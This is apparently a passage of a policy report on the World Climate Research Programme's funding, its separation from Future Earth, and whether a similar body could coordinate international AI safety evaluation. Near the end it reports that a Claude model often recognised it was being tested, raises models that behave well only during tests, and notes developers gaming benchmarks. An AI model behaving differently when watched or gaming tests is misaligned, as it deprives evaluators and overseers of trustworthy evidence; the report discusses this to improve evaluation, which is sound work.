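The rule that the lowest approved budget stands protects a poorer sponsor from commitments it cannot afford. The sponsors' actual payments are very unequal. The IOC agreed to pay $200,000 a year when it joined, and later $250,000. In 2020 it paid about 23,000 francs, roughly a tenth of what it had promised. Stammer and Cleugh give a higher figure for the IOC, around 20% of its support before and during the early 2000s, and put WMO's support at about 30% of its earlier level.

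WCRP (2024) describes how the JSC divides the fund. Each activity requests basic funding for its regular meetings, at least half of which must be online, and applies separately for training and one-off projects such as a conference or an assessment. A task force then drafts a budget for the JSC to approve. Project offices have separate agreements with WMO, so the JSC allocates only a small part of the money spent on coordination.

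### The accounts from 2015 to 2021

Stammer and Cleugh took the figures for 2015–2019 from external audits. The 2020 figures are estimates, except for net assets, which come from a draft audit.

| Year | Net assets of the fund | WMO's total payment | WMO's payment after salaries and office costs | IOC's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,848,000 | 2,042,000 | 540,000 | 110,500 |
| 2016 | 1,329,000 | 1,653,000 | 34,000 | 110,500 |
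| 2017 | 1,051,000 | 1,593,000 | −94,000 | 29,000 |
| 2018 | 1,048,000 | 1,601,000 | 376,000 | 29,000 |
| 2019 | 559,000 | 1,209,000 | −107,000 | 21,000 |
| 2020 | 880,000 | 1,254,000 | 243,000 | 23,000 |

The fund's net assets, meaning its savings after debts, fell by 70% in four years. In 2017 and 2019 the secretariat cost more than WMO's entire payment, so none of that payment was left for scientific coordination. Other contributors' money or the fund's savings presumably covered the shortfall. The secretariat had 7.6 full-time posts in 2005. By 2021 WMO paid for four posts in Geneva.

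The savings then recovered to 1.49 million francs by the end of 2021. The pandemic explains much of this, because spending on activities that year was only 17% of what the JSC had allocated, according to WCRP's *Budget and Expenditure* (2022). The balance can therefore be large because scientists are unable to meet, even if donors have not given more.

### The loss of the American grant

The US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates climate research across American agencies, became steadily more important to the fund. The National Science Foundation administered the program's grant.

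| Year | US grant | Expected income | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 222,000 | 730,000 | 30% |
| 2023 | 246,000 | 734,000 | 34% |
| 2026, if the grant had continued | 457,000 | 950,000 | 48% |

The WCRP had good reason to accept the money. The Americans had told it in 2022 that it could apply for a significant increase, while WMO's support was shrinking. But by 2026 one grant could have provided almost half the fund's income.

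In May 2025 the secretariat did not know whether the American grant would continue, so the finance committee planned for its loss. Under the worst case in the WCRP's *Financial Landscape And Opportunities*, income in 2026 would fall from 950,000 francs to 381,000. Losing the grant accounted for 80% of the drop, and a cut by WMO for the rest. The other countries, which were expected to give 150,000 francs in total, would have had to give four times as much to replace the grant. By April 2026 the WCRP had lost it.

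WMO added 20,000 francs for a group that works on weather and climate models, which brought the expected income to 401,000. The plan took the remaining 163,000 francs of spending from savings. Activities had asked for 1.24 million francs, and the WCRP could meet about 38% of their requests, or slightly more with WMO's extra payment:

| Recipient | Requested | Planned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six core projects | 645,000 | 275,000 | 43% |
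| Six Lighthouse Activities | 350,500 | 100,000 | 29% |
| WCRP Academy, which organises training | 135,000 | 70,000 | 52% |
| The JSC's own scientific projects | 110,000 | 45,000 | 41% |

The Lighthouse Activities fared worst, although the WCRP created them to make quick progress on its priorities. The finance committee started with a flat 40,000 francs for each core project and 15,000 for each Lighthouse Activity, then adjusted the amounts slightly. A flat rate is quick to set and avoids arguments but leaves little room for scientific priorities.

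Jan Polcher, a co-chair of GEWEX, told the JSC that the number of budget lines had doubled in six to eight years and that this might be spreading the money too thinly, according to WCRP (2025). Others agreed, but Pascale Braconnot, a JSC member, worried that a shorter list would overlook valuable work. Fanny Adloff, who directs the office for Earth system modelling, defended small payments because they can bring scientists from under-represented regions to a conference. Both sides have a point, since a few thousand francs can pay for a flight but is too little to start a new line of research.

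The WCRP also depended on the United States through its sponsors. Reuters' *UN weather agency reviews priorities as funding falls short* (2025) reports that WMO planned to cut posts because dozens of countries, including the United States, were late with their fees. Health Policy Watch's *WMO Calls for Countries to Ramp Up Early Warning Systems* adds that the United States had not paid its commitments for 2024 and 2025. UNESCO, the IOC's parent organisation, made a precautionary 30% cut while a "key donor country", probably the United States, reviewed UN agencies. The WCRP's sources of income were therefore less independent than they looked. More donors to the shared fund would have helped only partly, because WMO and the IOC would still have been short of money.

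The cuts fell first on meetings and travel. The JSC held its 2026 session online, and the plan left the secretariat almost no money for travel and none for training or new equipment. The JSC approved the reduced budget more than seven months before the year began, which gave the WCRP time to prepare. Without savings, the WCRP would have had to cut activities further.

### The 2027 budget and the search for donors

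The savings cannot support the WCRP for long. The 2026 plan puts them at about 700,000 francs at the end of 2025 and gives the same figure for the end of 2026, although spending 163,000 should leave about 537,000. In April 2026 they were found to be about 260,000 francs higher than the secretariat's cautious estimate. Even so, the WCRP expected that it could draw less from them in 2027 than in 2026.

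The JSC revised the 2027 budget to include the larger reserve and new money from New Zealand. Participants had complained that the JSC's own share looked too large compared with the core projects' shares, and the JSC increased the allocations for core activities.

Fundraising has moved slowly. The JSC decided in May 2025 to set up a fundraising committee, but a year later forming a fundraising team was still on its list of actions. By then the JSC had held initial talks with the Wellcome Trust, a British charitable foundation, and was preparing a presentation for financial companies that focused on CMIP and regional projections. It also considered giving large donors the title "Climate Champions".

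Banks and insurers use climate projections to price risk, so they have a reason to contribute. But participants at the April 2026 session asked how the WCRP would prevent donors from gaining undue influence. WMO guards against this by formally checking every private company and foundation before any engagement, even if the money goes through another institution. Many participants found this too onerous, and the secretariat agreed to look for a simpler procedure, at least for small amounts. Spending weeks checking a company that offers 5,000 francs for a conference would make little sense, though a small sponsor can still damage the WCRP's reputation.

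Some activities can raise money more easily than the programme as a whole. The project office for regional climate information arranged a contract with IDRC, a Canadian funder of research in developing countries, for work with African institutions. A donor can see what such a contract will produce, and this one also reduced institutional overheads. But money tied to one project does not pay for the JSC to compare that project with the others.

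### When funders issue joint calls

National agencies can coordinate their research spending without a common budget. The Belmont Forum, an international group of research funders, and JPI Climate, the European group whose workshop Dwyer and colleagues summarised, bring such agencies together. In a typical joint call, agencies agree on a topic and judge the proposals together, but each pays only the teams in its own country.

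Suppose countries A and B each offer 3 million francs and country C offers 1 million. Every project needs one team from each country, and each team costs 500,000 francs. A and B can afford six teams each, but C can afford only two, so only two projects can go ahead. These cost 3 million francs in total, leaving 4 million unspent. The agencies can avoid this if C adds money or if they accept projects without a team from C.

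In a joint call, as with the WCRP's shared fund, the funder with the least money can limit everyone else. But unlike a WCRP priority, a joint call comes with research grants from the start. Governments may also find joint calls easier to support than a central laboratory, because they don't have to pay for scientists abroad.

The WCRP could influence a joint call by suggesting its topic. If a call used a WCRP priority that the agencies had not already planned to fund, that would be good evidence of influence. Neither group is on the list of possible donors that the WCRP presented in 2025, which includes the European Commission, several governments and foundations. Their omission may be sensible, because joint calls mainly pay for research teams, while the WCRP is short of money for meetings and staff.

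The WCRP has direct contact with some national funders. In 2018 reviewers found that funding agencies no longer took part in the JSC's strategic discussions, but the participant list for its May 2025 session includes people from NASA, NOAA, the US Global Change Research Program and the European Union. They had a chance to hear the WCRP's priorities before planning their own calls for proposals. Three of the four organizations were part of the American government, so even this contact depended heavily on one country.

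### What the US$4 billion shows

Slingo cited the more than US$4 billion of national research behind the IPCC's sixth assessment as an example of the WCRP's "massive gearing". The ratio of research spending to coordination costs depends on what counts as coordination. The table compares the US$4 billion with six years of coordination costs, treating one franc as one dollar, which was roughly the exchange rate at the time.

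| What counts as coordination | Cost over six years | Research per franc |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings and other running costs, at the 2019 rate | 3.7 million | About 1,100 dollars |
| Support from sponsors and national institutions, 2015–2020 | 11.9 million | About 340 dollars |
| The same, plus project offices at the 2020 rate | 28.7 million | About 140 dollars |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because the project offices do much of the coordinating. But the US$4 billion includes work that countries would have funded anyway, so even a ratio of 140 is not evidence that the WCRP caused any of the research.

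The ratio would also double if the WCRP's coordination money halved and national research stayed the same, so the cuts of 2026 could make the programme look more successful.

The WCRP's cost of 28.7 million francs is about 0.7% of US$4 billion. If common standards and shared plans made the research even 1% more valuable, they would be worth US$40 million, more than they cost. That seems a modest improvement to expect, given what CMIP's common experiments let scientists compare. This supports paying for coordination, but it does not show that the WCRP spends the money on the right activities or that a central research budget would achieve less.

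Years of low spending offer some evidence of whether coordination money affects the research. The activities spent little in 2021, yet the IPCC still published its physical science report that August. Scientists had planned and run most of the simulations before the pandemic, so one year of low spending was unlikely to do much harm. In 2026 modelling centres began the CMIP7 simulations despite the cuts, but CMIP had its own office and sponsors. CLIVAR, which depends more on the shared fund for its meetings, told the JSC that limited funding was affecting its staffing and that online meetings worked less well.

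The United States has also cut NOAA's funding, so it will be hard to separate the effects of less coordination from those of less research. Countries whose research budgets have held steady would be a better test. If their scientists drop out of joint campaigns or stop using common standards, the loss of coordination money probably mattered.

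## Sister programmes, Future Earth and the WCRP's decision to stay separate

Merging research programmes is one way to spend less on coordination. In September 2011 the members of ICSU, one of the WCRP's three sponsors, endorsed a plan to merge the WCRP with three other research programmes on global environmental change. The other three merged into Future Earth, while the WCRP stayed separate. The results offer some evidence about the effects of merging, although the programmes also differed in subject and sponsors.

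### The three younger programmes

The International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme (IGBP) studied how living things and chemistry interact with the physical climate, for example through the carbon cycle. ICSU's general assembly first discussed the programme in Ottawa in 1984 and launched it at its next meeting, in Berne. Thomas Rosswall, a Swedish microbiologist, then set up an office in the Academy of Sciences in Stockholm, according to *The environment as seen through the life of a journal*.

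DIVERSITAS, which studied biodiversity, followed in 1991. The International Human Dimensions Programme (IHDP), which studied how people cause environmental change and respond to it, began in 1996. That was ten years after the IGBP, although Mooney, Duraiappah and Larigauderie (2013) write in *Evolution of natural and social science interactions in global change research programs* that the growing human impact on the planet was one motive for studying the Earth as a system in the mid-1980s.

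| Programme | Founded | Sponsor or host | Work that has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGBP | 1986 | ICSU | PAGES, a project on past climates and environments |
| DIVERSITAS | 1991 | ICSU among its sponsors; office at the natural history museum in Paris | A share in the Global Carbon Project |
| IHDP | 1996 | ICSU among its sponsors; secretariat at the United Nations University in Bonn | Earth System Governance Project |

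The IHDP let its projects end. Its report for 2008 describes one project that had just published its main findings and two that had begun to sum up their work. The IHDP had also just added the Earth System Governance Project, which studies the institutions and rules that affect the environment. That project has continued for about a decade since the IHDP ended. In 2026 it launched an international panel to assess research on governance, according to its *Introducing the International Panel on Earth System Governance* (2026).

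### The Earth System Science Partnership

In 2001 the four programmes set up the Earth System Science Partnership (ESSP) to study the Earth as a whole. It ran joint projects on carbon, food, water and health, and a regional study of monsoon Asia. By 2006 people in the programmes wanted the partnership assessed as soon as possible. ICSU and the International Group of Funding Agencies for Global Change Research commissioned a review the following year. The reviewers mainly examined what scientists, sponsors and users gained from taking part. In its cautious summary, the International Science Council wrote that the world clearly needed such coordination and that the ESSP should be able to provide it "in principle".

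The panels that reviewed the WCRP and the IGBP soon afterwards were blunter. *WCRP Review 2009* (2009) found that the ESSP had made relations between the programmes "more difficult", and that if people saw it as a separate, competing programme, it would weaken the others just as their work was becoming more useful to society. The IGBP's panel doubted whether the ESSP was needed. The WCRP's panel acknowledged, though, that the ESSP's own reviewers saw it more favourably.

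The ESSP's design explains much of the trouble. Four programmes have six relationships to manage between them, and adding a fifth body raises the number to ten. The joint projects presumably also drew on many of the same volunteers and funders as the programmes.

According to the International Science Council's *Review of the International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme*, the IGBP "lacks the focus and planning" to meet its challenges. The WCRP received almost the same criticism that year. If both programmes had this fault despite their different subjects, the cause may be how volunteer programmes work rather than who led them. However, ICSU and the funders were involved in both reviews, which ran at the same time, so the similar wording may partly reflect shared expectations.

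### How Future Earth was formed

Scientists and funders both pressed for something new. ICSU and its counterpart for the social sciences spent two years consulting researchers and identified five "grand challenges", on forecasting, observation, dangerous change, institutions and innovation. According to *Global Change Science*, the funders drew up their own list of needs, the Belmont Challenge. Their group, the Belmont Forum, then joined the alliance that founded Future Earth. The WCRP, by contrast, has no research funder among its sponsors.

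| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2011 | ICSU's members, meeting in Rome, endorse one programme to replace all four and the ESSP |
| June 2012 | The alliance launches Future Earth at the Rio+20 conference |
| December 2012 | The ESSP becomes part of Future Earth |
| January 2013 | The chairs and directors of all four programmes meet in London to discuss the transition |
| Late 2013 | Future Earth publishes its initial design |
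| 2015 | Future Earth begins its ten-year programme, having absorbed the IGBP, IHDP and DIVERSITAS |

The Rome plan included the WCRP among the programmes to be replaced, as shown by the title of *Earth System Sustainability Initiative (ESSI) replaces WCRP, IGBP, IHDP, DIVERSITAS and ESSP*, from the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT). A later SCNAT notice lists only the IGBP, IHDP, DIVERSITAS and the ESSP for replacement and describes the WCRP as a future partner. The WCRP's leaders still contributed to the design of Future Earth, which thanks them and the leaders of the other programmes for their help.

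Sponsorship probably strongly influenced the outcome. ICSU could reorganise the IGBP as its sponsor, but not the WCRP, which it co-sponsored with WMO and the IOC. In 2013 WMO, the sponsor that paid the most, was only an observer in Future Earth's founding alliance.

### What "co-design" meant

Future Earth asked scientists to choose their questions together with the people who would use the answers. *Transdisciplinary global change research* (Mauser, Klepper and colleagues, 2013) describes three stages: co-design, co-production and co-dissemination. In a dry region running short of water, for example, farmers, the water agency and researchers would first agree on what they need to find out. They would then do the research together, using local knowledge as well as models, and publish the results in a form farmers could use.

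Three of the paper's seven authors worked for organisations that were building Future Earth, so they had reason to favour the method. The paper's best example is hunger in Europe, which botanists and chemists in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries could not overcome by working separately. Agricultural universities later brought their knowledge together, and advisory services took it to farmers. Mauser and colleagues also admit that specialised research has been extremely successful, and that scientists who leave their discipline to work on such problems may face disapproval from their peers.

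In 2009, the WCRP's own reviewers supplied a good argument for co-design. Forecasting centres were sending predictions to regional meetings and getting little feedback, so they had difficulty developing forecasts of things that mattered locally, such as long dry spells within the rainy season in the semi-arid tropics. Scientists would probably have worked on dry spells sooner if they had asked farmers first.

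But a programme that took all its questions from users would probably neglect research whose importance users have no way of seeing. Hardly any farmer or mayor would have suggested studying how rising air dries out low clouds over the ocean, although this process affects how much the world will warm.

### The case for staying out

Slingo and colleagues report two main reasons for the WCRP's decision to stay separate from Future Earth. Climate scientists valued their growing links with weather research and the rest of WMO. They also feared that the WCRP would be overlooked within Future Earth's very broad agenda and that pressure for practical results would weaken its basic science.

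The first reason is strong because weather and climate models share many faults, including poor representation of storm clouds. The second is harder to judge. The 2009 panel thought the WCRP had left a better legacy in models and observations than the other programmes, but had a poorer record of working with social scientists. That could justify either specialising in physical science or joining people who had the strengths it lacked.

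### The case for joining

When the panel interviewed them in 2017, the leaders of ICSU and Future Earth regretted the WCRP's decision to stay separate. They thought it had wasted an opportunity and led to inefficiency, possible duplication and competition for money. Future Earth's network on the oceans, for example, needed CLIVAR, the WCRP's project on the ocean's role in climate. CLIVAR took part, but the two sides had to spend extra time on institutional arrangements.

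The panel agreed that there was no scientific reason to separate the physical climate from the rest of the Earth system. Plants need water to take up carbon, so predicting the carbon cycle requires predicting rain. The panel also heard that the split had fragmented the community that models the whole Earth system. In atmospheric chemistry, the WCRP's SPARC, Future Earth's IGAC and a WMO programme tended to share the same scientists, who could have planned more of their work together.

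The WCRP also joined Future Earth's projects on oceans, cities and disasters rather late. The JSC heard about the WCRP's dealings with Future Earth on cities only afterwards. This was a failure of communication inside the WCRP, and a merger might not have fixed it. People in the same organisation don't always cooperate easily either, as the WCRP's own regional groups show.

A single programme could also have given the field a single representative. Instead, the WCRP and Future Earth both took part in the research day at the UN climate talks, along with WMO and GCOS. Even so, the panel did not recommend a merger. It wanted the two programmes to collaborate much more closely, through joint projects and shared work on Earth system feedbacks. It also warned that the WCRP could lose scientists and funders if it failed to lead clearly.

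### What became of the projects

Many of the merged programmes' projects survived. The 2009 review named five IGBP projects that already worked with the WCRP:

| IGBP project | Subject | Partner in the WCRP in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| SOLAS | Exchange between the ocean surface and the lower atmosphere | Shared with the WCRP as a whole |
| IGAC | Atmospheric chemistry | SPARC |
| iLEAPS | Exchange between land ecosystems and the atmosphere | GEWEX |
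| PAGES | Past climates and environments | CLIVAR |
| AIMES | Models of the whole Earth system | Working group on coupled models |

All five projects appear in the WCRP's record of the JSC's May 2025 session, as does the Global Carbon Project, which began under the ESSP. This counts against the fear that a merger destroys research communities. But projects with partners outside the IGBP may have been unusually strong, and weaker ones could have closed without the WCRP noticing.

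Future Earth still seems to have many priorities after the merger. It had 19 global research projects in 2021, according to *Integrating science to address food and health within Global Agenda 2030*. DKN Future Earth, its German committee, now counts 27 global research networks. The change of name from "projects" to "networks" makes the two numbers hard to compare, but Future Earth may find it as difficult as the WCRP does to end projects.

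In May 2025 Future Earth told the JSC that it had members in 145 countries and more than 30,000 people involved. These figures indicate the reach of its network but don't measure how much research results from it. Its secretariat works through nine hubs, which should help it survive the loss of one host but probably makes it harder to manage. Future Earth's listed sponsors were the International Science Council, UNESCO and the Belmont Forum. The UN Environment Programme and the United Nations University, both members of the founding alliance, were no longer listed.

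Staying separate did not protect the WCRP's income. Funding agencies told the 2018 panel that they were still interested in the WCRP, but by then they were paying more attention to Future Earth. The WMO's payments fell too, although the WMO's own finances may explain that better than competition from Future Earth does.

### Working together again

The two programmes later agreed to cooperate more formally. In their joint announcement, Future Earth described their earlier contacts as largely "ad hoc". By 2025 the WCRP was an observer on Future Earth's governing council, and scientists from both were comparing how models simulate tipping points.

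Each year Future Earth also asks researchers for the most important recent findings, and a team of specialists writes them up for policymakers in a report called *10 New Insights in Climate Science*. One edition had 57 contributors, according to the Earth System Governance Project's *Earth System Governance scholars part of interdisciplinary team of leading global researchers*.

In May 2025 the JSC decided to rejoin this work for the 2026 report. WCRP experts would help to write it, but anything more would depend on whether the secretariat had time. The JSC also allowed the 2025 report to carry the WCRP's logo if the chair and the head of the secretariat approved it after checks. This arrangement requires little of the WCRP, which can stop whenever it likes, but it also makes a joint product dependent on a very small office.

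### What the comparison can show about mergers

The WCRP's survival is weak evidence that it was right to stay out of Future Earth. A specialised UN agency supported it and weather services wanted its results, while the IHDP had neither advantage. With that support, the WCRP might also have survived inside Future Earth. The programmes that merged might have fared worse alone.

Merging the other three programmes simplified the system, because a single relationship between Future Earth and the WCRP replaced the six among the original four. However, that relationship connects research on the carbon cycle with research on the physical climate, where scientists most need to work together, so one of the strongest scientific arguments for the WCRP to join still applied after the merger.

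Atmospheric chemistry allows a closer comparison, because IGAC moved to Future Earth while SPARC stayed in the WCRP, and many of the same scientists worked in both. Both projects are still running, though SPARC is now called APARC. If IGAC turned from basic chemistry to applied questions after 2015 and SPARC did not, the WCRP's fear of dilution would look justified. If their research developed in much the same way, the scientists' own interests and national grants probably mattered more than which programme each project belonged to.

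## Whether a similar body could steer AI safety research

Several international bodies also do overlapping work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Some assess evidence, one proposes research priorities, one pays for research, and a network of government institutes tests AI models together. A body like the WCRP could probably help them agree on methods and repeat each other's tests. It would have much less influence over the most capable AI models, because private companies own them, whereas the centres that take part in CMIP own their climate models.

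Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define AI safety research as technical work that makes AI more trustworthy and not merely more powerful. They concentrate on general-purpose AI, such as the language models behind chatbots, and divide the research into four areas:

- Risk assessment, such as measuring how much a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack
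- Development, such as removing dangerous material from the data a model learns from
- Control, which means watching a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves
- Societal resilience, such as repairing weak points in critical software quickly

### The bodies that already exist

| Body | Main job | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | Proposes research priorities | Scientists, companies, officials and civil society groups |
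| International AI Safety Report | Assesses evidence | Scientists, with the backing of 29 governments |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assesses evidence | 40 experts |
| International network of AI institutes | Develops and tries out evaluation methods | Nine countries and the European Union |
| Alignment Project | Funds research | Governments, companies and charitable funders |

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is the closest to the JSC's work of choosing priorities. It grew out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, with 13 countries. The writers sent their draft to a 14-member steering committee and all the participants, and revised it several times. The committee includes scientists from Berkeley, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic,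 Alibaba and Huawei contributed. Rivals can therefore agree on a list of research problems, but the list covers seven policy areas and commits nobody to work on any of them.

Two other bodies assess what scientists already know about AI, as the IPCC does for climate. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose latest edition is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The other body is a panel that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, the members' terms run until February 2029 and the panel will report every year. UN News describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, the month governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance.

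The network of institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in December 2025, when Britain also became its coordinator, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Members completed their first guide to good practice at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide advises evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable and getting a model's best performance.

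### Comparisons with the IPCC and CERN

Most people looking for a model for AI institutions turn to the IPCC, CERN or the UN's technical agencies. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts the proposals into seven types, including scientific assessment, joint research and enforcement of restrictions. Chatham House, a British think tank, discussed "a CERN for AI" when governments had only just begun to set up national institutes. It noted that no single global institution existed to promote or research safer AI.

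Others doubt the comparison with climate. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in geopolitical rivalry. It reported six ideas from a meeting of experts, including that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks* adds that climate scientists can forecast with large datasets and complex models, while AI researchers have no widely accepted method for long-term forecasts.

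Microsoft's *Global Governance* suggests asking which functions AI governance needs rather than which institution it should copy. Microsoft sells AI and may prefer several limited bodies to one strong regulator, but the advice is sensible. Unlike the accelerators that led to CERN, advanced AI models are already within reach of several companies, so a public laboratory would have to catch up with those companies or ask them for access.

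Extending the comparison to the WCRP is a further inference, based on the programme's record in climate research and what AI evaluators have published so far.

### What the joint tests have found

The network has published three joint tests, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Nine members took part in the third, which *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. They tested AI agents, models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. Their main aim was to learn how to test agents, and the scores mattered less.

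Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes translated 156 tasks into eight languages, and people who knew each language marked the results. One model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%. Each model attempted each task only once in each language, which leaves a good deal to chance:

margin of error ≈ 2 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.08

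A score of 46% in one language could easily have been 38% or 54% on a different set of similar tasks, so small differences between languages mean little.

Britain led the part on hacking. Three institutes ran two models on 119 exercises and changed one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. One model often reached its text limit, but doubling the limit hardly improved its results. The choice of exercises mattered most. These findings are useful in the same way as CMIP's common experiments, because they show evaluators which differences in method they can ignore.

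### Companies hold the models

A climate centre that joins CMIP runs its own model, whereas an AI evaluator usually has to ask a company for access or use the same service as the company's customers. Companies also carry out many of the safety assessments themselves, according to UNRIC's *AI explained*, a summary of the UN panel's findings.

Even among governments, a few institutes do most of the testing. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined who did what in the three joint tests. In each, the institutes in charge also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud for the third test, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own instruments. There is no record of Canada, a much richer country, running a model in any of the tests either. The documents do not show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role.

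An institute that only writes questions and marks answers cannot repeat the test when a new model appears. In the Atlantic experiment of 1974, by contrast, every country ran its own ships and could use them again afterwards. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test.

Companies promised more access in September 2026, when executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document with a voluntary commitment to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Several companies had also called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a company and examine its practices as well as its models.

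In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and others set out conditions for evaluators working inside AI companies. A company should not own the evaluating organisation, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control, and each company should admit several organisations so that the public can see where they disagree. These conditions are reasonable, but an evaluator may lose the work to a less strict one if no others insist on them. A coordinating body could help by getting many evaluators to ask for the same terms.

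### What evaluators can publish

CMIP's data are open to everyone, but AI evaluators have to withhold some of their material. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a chemical weapon might itself help someone make one. Published questions can also end up in later models' training data, which makes those models look better than they are.

Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure" for this reason. Evaluators would explain their aims and methods but withhold dangerous datasets and techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The US government's AI testing centre already works with a private test of this kind. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI wrote and keeps from the models' developers. Max Fenkell of Scale said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. His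 point is sound, though Scale has an interest in selling private tests. However, outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes, so at least one other institute should see them.

Competitors can share more safety research than one might expect. Bengio and colleagues identify "areas of mutual interest", in which companies or countries lose little by cooperating, and compare them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Their examples include thresholds for unacceptable risk and ways to verify that others keep their promises. It is not always clear which research belongs in these areas, though, because a method that makes an agent more reliable is good for safety and also makes the product easier to sell.

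The reports on the third joint test label the models A to F instead of naming them. This may make cooperation easier, but readers cannot tell which company has a problem to fix. In CMIP, readers can see which model has which error.

### Tests that wear out

Modellers can repeat CMIP's baseline experiments in every phase and still learn from them, but AI benchmarks, or standard tests, stop being useful sooner. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers regularly introduce new benchmarks, and developers then improve their scores on them, game them and saturate them. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them.

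Suppose a new benchmark is useful for a year, and the institutes take eight months to agree on it, run it and publish the results. The results would then be useful for only four months. CMIP's schedule, with years between phases, would be too slow for such a benchmark.

The institutes could keep the procedure fixed and replace the questions. They would run some models on both the old and new sets, much as scientists run an old and a new instrument side by side. If a model scores 90% on the old set and 60% on the new one, evaluators know roughly how much harder the new set is. This keeps a record going, but it costs more because someone has to write new questions constantly.

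A harder problem is that some models can tell when someone is testing them. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found that one of Anthropic's Claude models remarked on being tested so often that Apollo's results could not be reliable evidence of how well the model was aligned with human intentions. In the third joint test, an agent created a false identity as instructed and then advised using "such simulations responsibly". New questions would not solve this, because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass those too. Evaluators need more realistic test environments and need to compare test results with how the same systems behave in ordinary use.

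### Who would pay

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund that pays for research directly, which the WCRP has never done. The fund has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. Its 16 backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, as well as OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), which is roughly a fifth of the total.

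So governments can raise money for AI safety research at least once, but keeping it going may be harder. In February 2026 Capacity reported that a second round of grants was due later that year. The institute now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

Coordination would be cheap. The WCRP's coordination budget for 2026 was about 2% of the Alignment Project's awards. An AI body would also need engineers and computing to run tests, which would cost more than coordination alone but far less than developing a leading model. The source of the money matters more than the amount. Companies can reasonably help to fund basic research, but a body that judges their models should not depend on them for money. It should not depend on one government either, because that support can end, as the WCRP's American grant did.

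### What governments want to know

Governments have little reason to keep climate knowledge from each other, because a better rain forecast for India does not harm Brazil. They have more reason to withhold knowledge about AI, because a test that finds a model's hacking skills is useful to both defenders and attackers. A government may want to know what foreign models can do but keep quiet about its own companies' models.

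Governments already disagree about which bodies to support. The General Assembly approved the members of the UN panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). China and Russia voted in favour. The United States belongs to the network of institutes but did not take part in the third joint test. In August, Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the country also has its own voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models. China does not belong to the network, although Chinese scientists sit on the Singapore Consensus's steering committee.

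The 1974 experiment showed that some cooperation is possible between political rivals. But the American military limited where it could take place, and armed forces have at least as much reason to restrict tests of hacking or biological weapons. Joint work is more likely to succeed on risks that no government wants, such as AI agents that leak private data, or on methods that each country can apply at home without publishing the results.

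### A joint evaluation from design to publication

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a good example of such work by the institutes of Singapore and South Korea.

1. **Choosing the question.** The third joint test had suggested that agents mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is trying to trick them. The two institutes decided to study this.
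2. **Writing the scenarios.** Each institute contributed six office or personal tasks. In one, an agent has to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the last one. The notes also mention that the agent's own company may sue the other one, which only its own staff should see.
3. **Setting the criteria.** The institutes wrote specific yes-or-no questions for each task. Some asked whether the agent did the job correctly, and others whether it handled the data safely.
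4. **Building the test twice.** Each institute wrote its own software and set up its own email, calendars and files.
5. **Running it.** Both institutes ran three models ten times on all 12 scenarios, making 720 runs in total. A fourth model played the human user and also judged the results.
6. **Comparing and publishing.** They published both sets of scores in June 2026, with full scoring instructions for two of the scenarios.

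The table gives the share of runs in which the agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 17% | 15% |
| Singapore's six | B | 58% | 35% |
| Singapore's six | C | 23% | 27% |
| South Korea's six | A | 21% | 20% |
| South Korea's six | B | 36% | 32% |
| South Korea's six | C | 19% | 18% |

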